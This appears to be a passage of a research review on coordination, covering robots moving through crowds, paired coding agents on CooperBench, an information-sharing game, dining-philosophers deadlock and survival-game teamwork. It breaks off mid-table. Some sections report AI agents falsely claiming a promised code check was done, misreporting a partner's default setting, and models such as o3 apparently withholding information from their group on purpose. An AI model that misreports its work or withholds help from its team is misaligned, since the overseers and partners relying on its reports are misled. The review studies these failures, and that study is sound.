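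In 61 complete journeys, the joint planner did so in 8% of runs and the removed pedestrians had done so in 5%. The figure was 32% for the dynamic window approach, a widely used method that tries out short movements and drops those that would end in a collision, and 25% for a policy learned by trial and error in simulation. These runs were easier for the software because at each moment it received the next step of the real person's path as its goal. In 181 shorter runs, where it received only the start and the end, the figures were 5% for the joint planner, 0% for the people, 24% for the dynamic window approach and 17% for the learned policy.

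Recorded pedestrians can't step aside for a robot, so runs that use recordings don't test whether it helps the robot to expect cooperation. The crowd had also already made room for the pedestrian removed from the recording, so there was guaranteed to be a gap. Trautman and Patel called the lack of real-world trials a "crucial asterisk" on their results.

After retraining in a crowded simulated corridor, the learned policy froze or wandered, and in 71% of runs its path was at least a quarter longer than the person's. After retraining in a sparse corridor, it came too close to people in 21% of runs.

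### Less freezing without cooperation

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes navigation software that assumes no help from pedestrians. The software uses a depth camera to pick out the people who are closing in on the robot, predicts where they will be shortly, and draws a boundary around those positions. It then turns the robot by the smallest angle that avoids the enclosed zone, passing behind people where it can. In this way it tries to keep the robot out of situations where it would freeze.

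In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, a robot using Frozone to steer a learned policy reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for the dynamic window approach and 10% for the learned policy alone. With five people moving at random, Frozone did no better than either. When a simulated pedestrian walked straight at the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it, the robot froze every time with all three rival methods and never with Frozone.

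That test involved one pedestrian, so it can't show how the method performs in a crowd. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues designed the method for up to one person per square metre, and above that density the software hands control back to the learned policy. They also concede that they can't eliminate freezing without human cooperation. Trautman had accepted that noncooperative methods work below some density, but where that density lies remains in dispute. In the cafeteria, the noncooperative planner was already unsafe in more than half its runs at about 0.3 people per square metre.

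### Does better prediction help at all?

If Trautman and Krause are right, forecasting each person's movements more accurately should help little in tight spaces. Two laboratory studies have tested something close to this.

Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested a self-balancing robot in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres with up to three people. The same controller predicted people's movements either with a neural network or by assuming they would keep their current velocity. When people walked naturally, the network's average prediction error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 metres for the constant-velocity assumption. The network also predicted better when a person ignored the robot or suddenly turned back. Yet the robot was not significantly safer or faster with the network in any of the three conditions.

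Poddar and colleagues offer two explanations. The forecasts may still be too inaccurate for such a small room, with errors often near a metre. Or the robot and the crowd may affect each other's motion so much that the forecast stops being valid as soon as the robot leaves the path the network predicted for it.

In a larger study, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026), Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues had 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse work in pairs, building towers of blocks on tables around the edge of a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove between the tables. The robot used one of five methods: ignoring the people, assuming they stood still, assuming they moved at constant velocity, or using one of two models that allow for cooperation.

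Teams completed fewer goals per second when prediction errors were smaller. The robot that ignored everyone produced higher team productivity than either cooperative model. The task still needed coordination, but people had to do all the avoiding because this robot could not perceive them. It moved at no more than 0.3 metres a second. Participants reported more discomfort around it than around one of the cooperative models.

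Stratton and colleagues measured how much robots and people each did to avoid collisions, using a score that is positive when an agent moves to prevent a coming collision and negative when it moves towards one. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04. The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms and the Michigan one under 25. The researchers suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

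These results partly support Trautman's argument, since forecasting people more accurately did not make the robots better at moving among them. But his remedy depends on people helping to avoid collisions, and here they mostly left that to the robot. A planner that expects someone to make half the swerve will also forecast wrongly if that person doesn't swerve at all, at least until it detects the error.

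### Learned policies in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems use a learned policy, a neural network trained in simulated crowds to turn what the robot senses into its next movement. These policies seldom freeze, but they still hit people. The policy in *TASC* (2026) reached its goal in 93.4% of simulated runs with five pedestrians and 78.8% with ten. It ran out of time in fewer than one run in 200. Collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% of runs to 17.4%, while collisions with walls rose from 1.9% to 3.6%. Most failures were therefore collisions with pedestrians, and their share was greater in the larger crowd.

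The failures can also come from sensing. In *SNAP* (2026), success fell from 82.0% with 10 simulated pedestrians to 73.2% with 16, but faster pedestrians caused much more trouble than additional ones. The researchers attribute this to the robot's field of view, a five-metre square that a fast pedestrian crosses before the robot has time to react.

It is doubtful how much these experiments measure coordination. The simulator in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) has 20 people who avoid one another but do not react to the robot. This stops a policy from scoring well by pushing through the crowd and relying on simulated people to move aside. But because only the robot adapts, it and the people do not interact in Markkula and colleagues' sense of the word. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) mixes pedestrians who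 respond to the robot with others who don't, which is probably closer to the Michigan and Toulouse results.

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) trained a robot policy by replaying the movements of real pedestrians from online videos. The policy succeeded in 81.2% of test runs, against 70.0% and 58.1% for policies trained in the same scenes with modelled pedestrians. Replay keeps the crossings and yielding that models tend to lose. However, the people in the videos were yielding to each other, not to the robot.

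Trials outside the laboratory remain small. In *Following Is All You Need* (2025), a robot chose people going its way and followed them down a busy 150-metre campus corridor, meeting more than 40 people without a collision. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes 20 crossings of a science museum on a holiday, often among about ten visitors at a time, with no collisions or freezing. The busy-corridor run in *NavIsaacLab* (2026), which used a policy trained purely in simulation, was only a demonstration. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) presents one illustrated run at an exhibition venue as its real-world evidence, and the researchers write that they still need quantitative field studies.

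### From staged runs to daily use

Twenty crossings without a collision are weak evidence that a robot is safe, because a robot that hit somebody in one crossing out of eight would still complete twenty without a collision about 7% of the time. A robot that crosses the same hall fifty times a day needs a collision rate hundreds of times lower than one in eight, and no trial of twenty crossings could show whether the robot achieves that. Small trials are better at exposing bad planners. Trautman and Patel suggested interpreting replay studies in this way, to rule out methods that would probably fail in the real world.

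The experimental setup also changes how people behave. The cafeteria had signs at the doors and an operator close to the robot, and Trautman and colleagues thought the operator probably influenced the crowd. In the museum, the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors walked around a person as well as a machine. Participants in Michigan and Toulouse were told not to talk to each other, so they couldn't settle who goes first in the easiest way, by speaking.

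Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis (2024), in *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios*, found that robots are often demonstrated in oversimplified scenes. In their simulations, performance dropped most in dense and narrow spaces. Some newer tests use much denser crowds than the cafeteria's. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), for example, tests densities of up to 2.33 people per square metre, but in simulation.

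Short trials are least informative about how people behave once a robot is familiar. One diner at Caltech noticed the robot turning on the spot in search of a way out and kept moving to stay in front of it, which the team called the "robot dance". The joke was harmless, but a delivery robot that met the same diner every day might have more trouble. The cafeteria study compared planners and crowd densities but did not track whether regulars changed their behaviour over the three months. In warehouses, where many mobile robots already work, concerns about safety and efficiency still keep people and robots from moving freely in the same areas, according to Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues.

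## Benchmarks that give the same work to one agent and to two

Coding benchmarks can give the same work to one agent and to two, so they test more directly whether working alongside other agents is harder than working alone. Trials of robots in crowds can't hold the work fixed, because crossing a full hall is a harder job than crossing an empty one.

### Two requests for one function

Khatua and colleagues built CooperBench for this purpose. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages, and each task pairs two features (small additions or fixes). In one task, one agent must keep an image editable after the program saves it, while another must make a backup copy whenever saving would overwrite a file. Both changes belong in the same saving function.

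Eight of the researchers, all with a background in software engineering, wrote the features and tests, starting from real changes that contributors had made to the libraries. The average solution changes 52 lines in one or two files. The researchers also wrote joint solutions that pass the tests for every feature in a group, to make sure the features are compatible. But in 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged without changes.

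Each agent in a pair sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message reaches the partner at its next step. When both finish, the version-control program git tries to merge their changes. If git fails, the evaluation keeps both sides of each conflict, and if that fails too, a small language model resolves trivial differences such as indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. A solo agent gets both features and writes them into one copy, so it has nothing to merge.

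| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of solo success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 73% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the pairs' results in the top two rows as about 25% success. Models that coded well alone also did worse in pairs. MiniMax-M2, the third-best coder alone, kept the smallest share of its success.

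The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers attribute this to agents having effort to spare for coordinating only on easy tasks. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though, because a pair can't score much lower than a solo agent on tasks the solo agent nearly always fails.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought its own feature, some of this fall would have happened even without trouble between the agents, because every feature has to work. If the features were independent, a 68.6% success rate for two would mean that each passed about 83% of the time, so three would all pass 57% of the time and four 47%. The observed rates are well below these, so the extra agents probably did interfere with one another. The 46 tasks must also have been unusually easy, since pairs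 solved them more than twice as often as they solved the benchmark as a whole.

The loss also occurs outside programming. Khatua and colleagues cite an earlier maze-solving benchmark in which 32 models worked alone, with a copy of themselves, or with a different model. Paired models could communicate in any format. Models that did well alone often did much worse with a partner.

### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

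Khatua and colleagues ran the pairs with messaging switched off, and the results hardly changed. GPT-5 pairs passed 27.9% of tasks either way, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs passed 25.9% with messaging and 27.3% without it. When messaging was available, the agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on it.

The messages did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent laid out a plan in the first message, the pair had a conflict 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named specific line numbers more often, about 33 times per run, compared with 23 for pairs that had conflicts. These are correlations, and early planning may be easier on tasks that are easier to divide, though it went with fewer conflicts in seven of the eight difficulty bands.

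To avoid a conflict, the agents only need to agree on where each will edit, but to pass the tests they also need to agree on what they are building. A case from Jinja, a library for filling in templates such as web pages, shows the difference. Jinja can group a list of users by city. One agent had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the few lines that list the function's inputs.

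The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and who would edit what. To avoid a clash, the agent responsible for reversing the order put both options into its version. The other agent had mentioned that the upper-and-lower-case option should be off by default, but the reversing agent reported it as on. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the task failed.

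The instructions may have pushed the agents in this direction. They required exact file paths and line ranges and directed the agents to "coordinate line-by-line to ensure no overlap" in their changes, but didn't direct them to compare default values or the form of their data. Khatua and colleagues developed this wording by revising the prompt after each kind of failure they saw, and they report that the revisions brought only marginal gains.

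To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs closely and assigned a cause to each:

- In 42%, the cause was *expectation*. An agent had clearly said what it was doing, and its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, it was *commitment*. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done, but the merged program had no such check.
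- In 26%, it was *communication*. In one run, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer.

With 50 runs, the difference between 42% and 32% could easily be due to chance. Their scheme is also only one of several for sorting the failures of multi-agent systems.

*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reproduces a failed exchange in which one agent warned that there would be a conflict if its partner also added the first agent's part of a file. The partner answered that it would add the complete section, including that part. The merged program ended up with the partner's version, which was wrong.

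Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to such behaviour. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's copy of the code has to rely on the partner's claims about what is in it.

### How much of the gap comes from separate workspaces

A pair lacks information even before either agent makes a mistake, so it is unclear how much of the gap between one agent and two comes from poor coordination.

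People can cope with that handicap. In the October 2026 conference version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three out of ten. They conclude that the overhead of splitting the work is not the root cause of the agents' failures. Weak coding can't fully explain the failures either, because even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time in pairs. But separate workspaces may still harm agents, since agents may depend on seeing the code far more than people do.

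A better test is to let the agents share their code. CooperBench (2026), the project that maintains the benchmark, did this in May 2026 on about 50 of the tasks. It ran a newer model, GPT-5.5, in both Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source one.

| Arrangement | Codex | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 24 of 47 (51%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Two agents, no shared code | 13 of 48 (27%) | not reported |
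| Two agents sharing code through git | 28 of 50 (56%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| A lead agent and a member | 31 of 50 (62%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Without shared code, GPT-5.5 pairs kept 53% of the solo success rate, about the same as GPT-5 pairs had in the original study. Sharing code through git closed the gap between pairs and the solo agent in Codex, but in mini-SWE-agent pairs still trailed by 14 points. A sample of 50 is small enough for chance to matter. A companion report by CooperBench (2026) gives 25 successes out of 50 for the same git arrangement in Codex, compared with 28 in the table.

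The companion report also covers the full benchmark, where GPT-5.5 solved 56% of tasks alone and 51% in pairs that shared code. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from agents not seeing each other's work. The remaining five points appear to come mainly from difficulty combining the two agents' work. In 72% of the failures among pairs sharing code, the submitted program was too broken for any test to run.

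On the full benchmark, two agents did better than one when one of them was in charge. The lead agent and the member each built a feature, then the lead merged the member's code into its own and reran the tests. This arrangement solved 61% of the tasks but was slower than one agent, because the lead typically kept working for another two minutes after the member had finished. It also depended heavily on a shared notepad. When CooperBench removed the notepad in a trial on the smaller set, successes dropped from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46. Two agents therefore don't always do worse than one, but the arrangement that beats the solo agent ends with one agent holding all the code and responsible for both features.

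Another design keeps the agents equal and puts them in the same live copy of the code. In *AgentRoom* (2026), each agent claims a file before editing it and posts what it is doing for the others to see. Its main tests produced no *semantic conflicts*, in which edits combine cleanly but don't work together. An earlier system called CodeCRDT, in which agents had to infer one another's intentions from file changes, reportedly had a semantic conflict rate of 5–10%. The two figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly. But in a comparison with equal computing budgets, *AgentRoom* attributes the gain to the announcements rather than to the shared copy.

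The tests also have faults. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Relic* and rejected 183 of its 652 tasks, usually because the tests required something that the written request left open or never mentioned. One request asked for JSON and CSV support, while the tests also required YAML. Such faults lower the scores of both solo agents and pairs. On the remaining 469 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 66% alone, 59% in pairs sharing code and 74% with a lead agent. Solo agents still beat equal pairs, and the gap grew from five points to seven.

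Du and colleagues had something to gain from the audit, since dropping the faulty tasks moved their system from just below the lead-agent arrangement to above it. This is less of a concern for their smaller experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, which compares one model with itself on 47 tasks. One agent solved 26 tasks and two equal agents solved 13, so a model from a different company also lost about half its performance. Two agents that could propose their own rules, which the software then enforced, solved 28. Their two-task lead over the solo agent is too small to mean anything, but the improvement from 13 to 28 is large.

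### Work that comes apart and work that doesn't

CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) compared several ways of organising GPT-5.5 agents on 14 pairs of features, chosen because they were closely linked. One agent working alone solved 5 pairs. Two agents working in turn, the second starting from the first's finished code, also solved 5. They solved 8 when the first agent had to leave a small test of its feature and the second had to keep that test passing. Agents working at the same time solved 2, or 3 when they also left tests for a final repair step.

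The report attributes the problem to merging. Across 28 pairs of features, agents working at the same time broke something that a solo agent had got right in 7 cases, while agents working in turn never did. An agent that starts from finished code is close to doing a solo task, because the code it builds on no longer changes in response to what it does. The project ran each arrangement only once, so the difference between 5 and 8 may be luck, and on another 14 pairs the rule about tests did not help (8 successes against 9). Still, both arrangements with agents working at the same time did worse than the solo agent.

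Two agents have a hard time building features that must fit into the same few lines of code. Large jobs with many separate parts should suit them better, and several companies now sell coding agents that can hand parts of a job to helpers. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these products, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, on 354 tasks with helpers switched on and off. The main agent decided whether to use helpers and how many. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on three of the paper's benchmarks, first with helpers switched on and then with them off.

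| Type of task | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one issue in existing software (100 tasks) | 71 / 71 | 59 / 83 | 59 / 77 |
| Rewriting code in another language (150 tasks) | 41 / 40 | 27 / 43 | 39 / 37 |
| Building a library from a written description (26 tasks) | 58 / 35 | 65 / 58 | 46 / 58 |

Helpers never raised the success rate on single fixes, and they lowered it by many points for two of the products. Two of the three products did better with helpers when building a library from a description, but there were only 26 of these tasks, so a difference of 8 points amounts to two tasks. Averaged over everything, switching helpers on changed scores by between −11.9 and +2.3 points, and the agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model.

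Missing information is a less plausible explanation for these results than for the CooperBench results, because the main agent had the whole request and could share any of it with its helpers. It still had to divide the job sensibly and leave time to assemble the pieces, and Li and colleagues describe a run where that went wrong. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17 minutes it handed 22 commands to 20 helpers and waited for all of them to report back, assuming they had two hours. Two reported, but the other 18 were still working at the deadline. The main agent had neither tested the program nor noticed that one of its basic commands was missing. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

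*TeamBench* (2026), which forces agents into separate roles, found roughly the same pattern. Teams improved results where a single agent struggled and worsened them where a single agent already performed well. The study also included 40 sessions with people in the same roles. Teams of people put more effort into passing missing information between roles, while people paired with agents often ended up quickly approving whatever they got back.

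### When helping costs nothing

Coding tasks mix several difficulties, since agents have to write good code, divide the work and fit the parts together within a limit on time or steps. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed nearly all of these difficulties. In their game, ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times without penalty. Agents keep the pieces they send.

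The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent earns only from the tasks it submits, so sending a piece does not affect the sender's earnings. Unlike the two drivers on the narrow street, these agents have no conflicting interests and no tie to break. The best policy is to ask for everything missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit immediately.

The upper reference score comes from a simple script that follows this policy. An agent collects its pieces in one round and submits in the next, so each of the ten agents can finish two tasks about every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, that makes about 200 tasks in total. The script completed 204 because information spreads during the game, so later tasks need fewer requests.

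The language models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the ceiling, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, and o3, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, reached 17%. A low score could mean that a model withholds information, or that it is bad at asking for pieces and finishing tasks. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sends out every useful request and the agents decide whether to answer, so a shortfall probably means that they withhold, delay or falsify information. In the other, software answers every request truthfully and the agents only have to ask and submit, so a shortfall suggests a lack of skill.

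| Model | Normal play | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

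The clearest contrast is between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the software answered all requests, o3 came close to the best possible result, so it understood the game. When its only job was to help others, the group completed 15% of what it could have. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped readily but made poor requests. Yadav and colleagues also examined the private reasoning that agents wrote before acting, and concluded that the models that did poorly often withheld information deliberately. The plain-language summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes some agents acting as if they were haggling or competing.

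The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Its score dropped from 50% to 17% when the software took over making requests, although this should have made the game easier. In normal play it had answered about 95% of the requests it received, so it does not seem to have been refusing to cooperate. The software sends far more requests than o3-mini's copies do, and the volume may have overwhelmed the model or changed how it treated each request. If so, the automated version measures something besides willingness to help, and the same effect may partly explain the low figures for GPT-5-mini and o3. Still, those two models had answered only 45% and 60% of requests in normal play, which supports the conclusion that they withheld information.

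Yadav and colleagues found that spelling out the best policy step by step roughly doubled the output of models that lacked skill, and that a small bonus for sharing helped the ones that withheld. They found no relation between a model's general ability and its score in the game. With only eight models, all released in 2025, that is weak evidence about ability in general, but the results for o3 and o3-mini show that a more capable model can be the worse partner.

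## Experiments on acting at the same time and with unfamiliar partners

In the information-sharing game, an agent that answered a request late slowed its group down but blocked nobody. Two drivers at a gap in the road can block each other completely, because each has to choose before seeing what the other does. Researchers have put language models in that position, and have also paired them with partners they had agreed nothing with in advance.

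### Five philosophers and five forks

In the dining philosophers problem, credited to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, several philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both of the forks beside her to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their right at the same moment, each waits for a neighbour to put one down, and nobody eats. Computer programs get stuck the same way when each holds one file and waits for a file that another program holds.

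In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the philosophers. At each step a model could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held, or wait. It could see only its own two forks. The instructions told it to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. The eight conditions varied whether there were three or five philosophers, whether they moved all at once or in turn, and whether neighbours could send each other short messages. GPT-5.2 played 20 games in each condition. The table gives the share of games that ended in deadlock.

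| Philosophers | All at once, no messages | All at once, with messages | In turn, no messages | In turn, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 95% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Five | 25% | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Moving in turn helps because each philosopher can react to what has already happened. Suppose each picks up a first fork only when both of hers are free. In a deadlock every philosopher holds one fork, so the last to pick one up must have done so when her other fork was already taken, which the rule forbids. Philosophers who follow the rule and move in turn therefore never deadlock. If they all move at once, each sees two free forks at the start, and if they all reach to the right, they deadlock at the first step despite following the rule.

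In one game with three philosophers played by GPT-5.2, two decided to "follow a consistent order and pick up my right fork first". The third reasoned much the same way, and the game ended in deadlock. A consistent order is the standard solution, but it has to be an order of the forks. If the forks are numbered and each philosopher picks up her lower-numbered one first, the philosopher between the highest-numbered fork and fork 1 starts on the opposite side from the others, which prevents deadlock.

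Groups of three philosophers got stuck more often than groups of five, probably because fewer of them have to make the same choice to get stuck. If each philosopher tossed a coin to choose left or right, all three would pick the same side one time in four, and all five one time in sixteen.

Messages made GPT-5.2 worse at the table of five, where deadlocks rose from 5 to 13 in 20 games. A message reached the neighbour one step late, after the sender had already moved, and GPT-5.2's moves matched its stated intentions only 29% of the time. The other two models in the first version of the study changed little. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 11 deadlocks to 12, and Grok 4.1 from 14 to 12.

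Hasan and BusiReddyGari later revised the paper and dropped the games with three philosophers, because players who chose at random deadlocked in about 60% of them. The first version's main result, deadlock rates of 95% or more in some simultaneous conditions, came from those games. The revision also added two models and a random player at the table of five.

| Player (five philosophers, no messages) | Deadlock, all at once | Deadlock, in turn |
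|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

When everyone moved at once, every model deadlocked more often than random play did, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance. Taking turns solved the problem for three of the five models. The other two, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, failed in a different way. About 36% of Claude's moves in its failed games were waits, and the games ran out with players holding forks and nobody eating, which the researchers also count as deadlock.

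The revision then tested remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed most. Three rounds of discussion before each move cut its deadlocks from 90% to none in 20 games. So did one extra paragraph of instructions telling even-numbered philosophers to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. Asking the model to predict its neighbours' moves brought the rate down to 5%, while letting it remember earlier steps made no detectable difference. Hasan and BusiReddyGari concluded that the fault lay more in the protocol around the model than in the model's abilities. The evidence supports this, but one team wrote the instructions for every seat, and a rule about odd and even numbers doesn't help a philosopher whose neighbour hasn't been given it.

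Newer models still deadlock. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of a model take turns for five rounds, in an order reshuffled each round. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Each group of five ate between 1.4 and 2.6 meals per game on average, depending on the model.

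The experiment also shows how a badly chosen score can hide failure. The scoring formula mostly rewarded avoiding deadlock, so Mistral Small, a smaller model, scored 0.83, about the same as Claude and Grok, without eating any meals.

### Handing over and acting together

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested timing in a much richer environment. In their benchmark, ALEM, three agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters in a survival game that can last 10,000 steps. Some jobs need more than one agent. In a handover, one agent starts on a block of ore and another must finish it within a time limit of 9 to 17 steps at the easiest setting and 3 to 6 at the hardest. In a synchronous task, two or three agents must stand on different sides of the same target, face it and act in the same step.

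The experiment tested thirteen language models, each in a team of three copies of itself. Handovers were easier for the models than the strictest synchronous tasks, which give no reward unless all three agents act at the same time. On those strictest tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 18% of the possible reward and the next-best models earned 9%.

Messages helped agents coordinate in this game. When Tessera and colleagues removed them at the hardest setting, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% of the maximum, and the score of Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Their scores on ordinary tasks changed much less. The philosophers' messages arrived too late to use, but an ALEM agent can propose a joint action several steps ahead, so a short delay does no harm. More than a third of Gemini's messages dealt with timing, compared with about a fifth of Gemma's.

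Tessera and colleagues conclude that coordination is a distinct bottleneck for language-model agents. Their best evidence is that GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score on ordinary tasks (11.8% at the hardest setting) but earned only 4.2% of the coordination reward, less than half as much as a smaller Gemma model. This shows that a model can do relatively well on ordinary tasks and still coordinate poorly, but not that coordination is the main thing holding these agents back. Averaged over all thirteen models, the teams earned 5.6% of the ordinary reward and 6.9% of the coordination reward, so most of them did badly at both. Their total score also stayed near 6% at every difficulty, even though the harder settings shorten the handover times and require more agents. Three of the researchers played one session at the hardest setting and earned 24.4% of the ordinary reward and 18.9% of the coordination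 reward.

### Agreeing without discussion

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, November 2026) reported a contrary result. In its simulations, two to six robots divided up an equal number of destinations on a 20-by-20 grid. Each robot ranked the destinations, and the robots exchanged rankings once. When several wanted the same destination, each independently named the robot that should have it. If they all named the same robot, it got the destination.

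In one of their examples, robot 1 is three steps from goal G and five from goal H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. If robot 1 takes G, the team finishes in eight steps, because robot 2 has to walk to H. If robot 2 takes G, the team finishes in five. Both robots know all the distances, so both should name robot 2 for G, although robot 1 is closer.

Seven small open models faced 8,511 such conflicts. Five of the seven agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time, and the best, Gemma 4 12B, agreed 99% of the time. Most conflicts involved only two robots, which would agree half the time if they named a winner at random. Llama 3.2 3B agreed 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 61%, not far above chance.

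These robots, run by identical copies of a model, decided separately much as the philosophers do, but their identical reasoning helped them. Each philosopher decides what to do with her own hands, and the table needs the philosophers to do different things. The robots instead decided who should go, so the team needed every copy to give the same answer. Their numbers already distinguished them from one another. Sinishaw and colleagues also told each model that the others were identical to it and gave them all the same facts. Two cars from different companies would not have this information.

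Agreement didn't guarantee a good result, either. Teams needed 13.2 steps on average under the best possible assignment and 16.1 under a greedy rule that sends each robot to its nearest goal. The two Gemma models finished within 0.6 steps of the best assignment, while both Llama models took more than 17 steps, worse than the greedy rule. Besides settling conflicts badly, the Llama models seem to have ranked the goals poorly to begin with, since they were even slower when a fixed rule settled every conflict for them.

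### Copies and strangers

Pairing an agent with a copy of itself is *self-play*. Almost all the teams described so far worked this way. *Cross-play* pairs an agent with one developed separately. An agent capable of *zero-shot coordination* does well with an unfamiliar partner without earlier practice together or agreement about the task. Developers may still agree beforehand on general principles, as long as these are not specific to the game.

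Tessera and colleagues built six teams, each from three different models. All six earned less coordination reward than the same models had averaged in teams of copies, with a mean loss of 3.3 percentage points. Five of the six did better on ordinary tasks, so mixing models didn't make the agents worse overall. Six teams is a small sample, and the results also depended on which model had which role.

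Researchers who train agents by trial and error have known about this problem for years, largely from two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but their own. Together they must play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They learn about their own cards from a limited number of hints, each naming a colour or a number, so good players use conventions that give hints extra meaning. Under one convention, any card that a hint points to should be played. Two programs that train together can develop conventions like this, but a program from another training run may learn different ones and misread every hint.

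In Overcooked, a video game set in a cramped kitchen, cooks have to pass ingredients and keep out of each other's way. Micah Carroll and colleagues reported in 2019 that agents trained only with copies of themselves did much worse when they cooked with people.

One remedy, a 2020 training method called *other-play*, stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. If swapping two colours leaves the game unchanged, an agent must not depend on its partner treating those colours differently. According to Hayler and colleagues, the best methods for zero-shot coordination now score above 24 in Hanabi, while experienced people score above 20. They cite an earlier test in which the strongest language models averaged about 15, even with extra software that made deductions for them.

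### The cat, the dog and the light bulb

Hanabi requires memory and planning as well as coordination, so it is impossible to tell from a bad score what went wrong. Hayler and colleagues therefore used much smaller games. In one, Cat and Dog, two players, Alice and Bob, are on either side of a wall. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can give up, lose 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal too, or choose whether to switch on a light on Bob's side without losing points. Bob can then guess the animal or decline to guess. They share the score.

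| What Alice and Bob do | Joint score |
|---|---|
| Alice gives up | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall, Bob names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Alice uses the light, Bob reads it as she meant | 10 |
| Alice uses the light, Bob reads it the other way round | −10 |
| Alice uses the light, Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |

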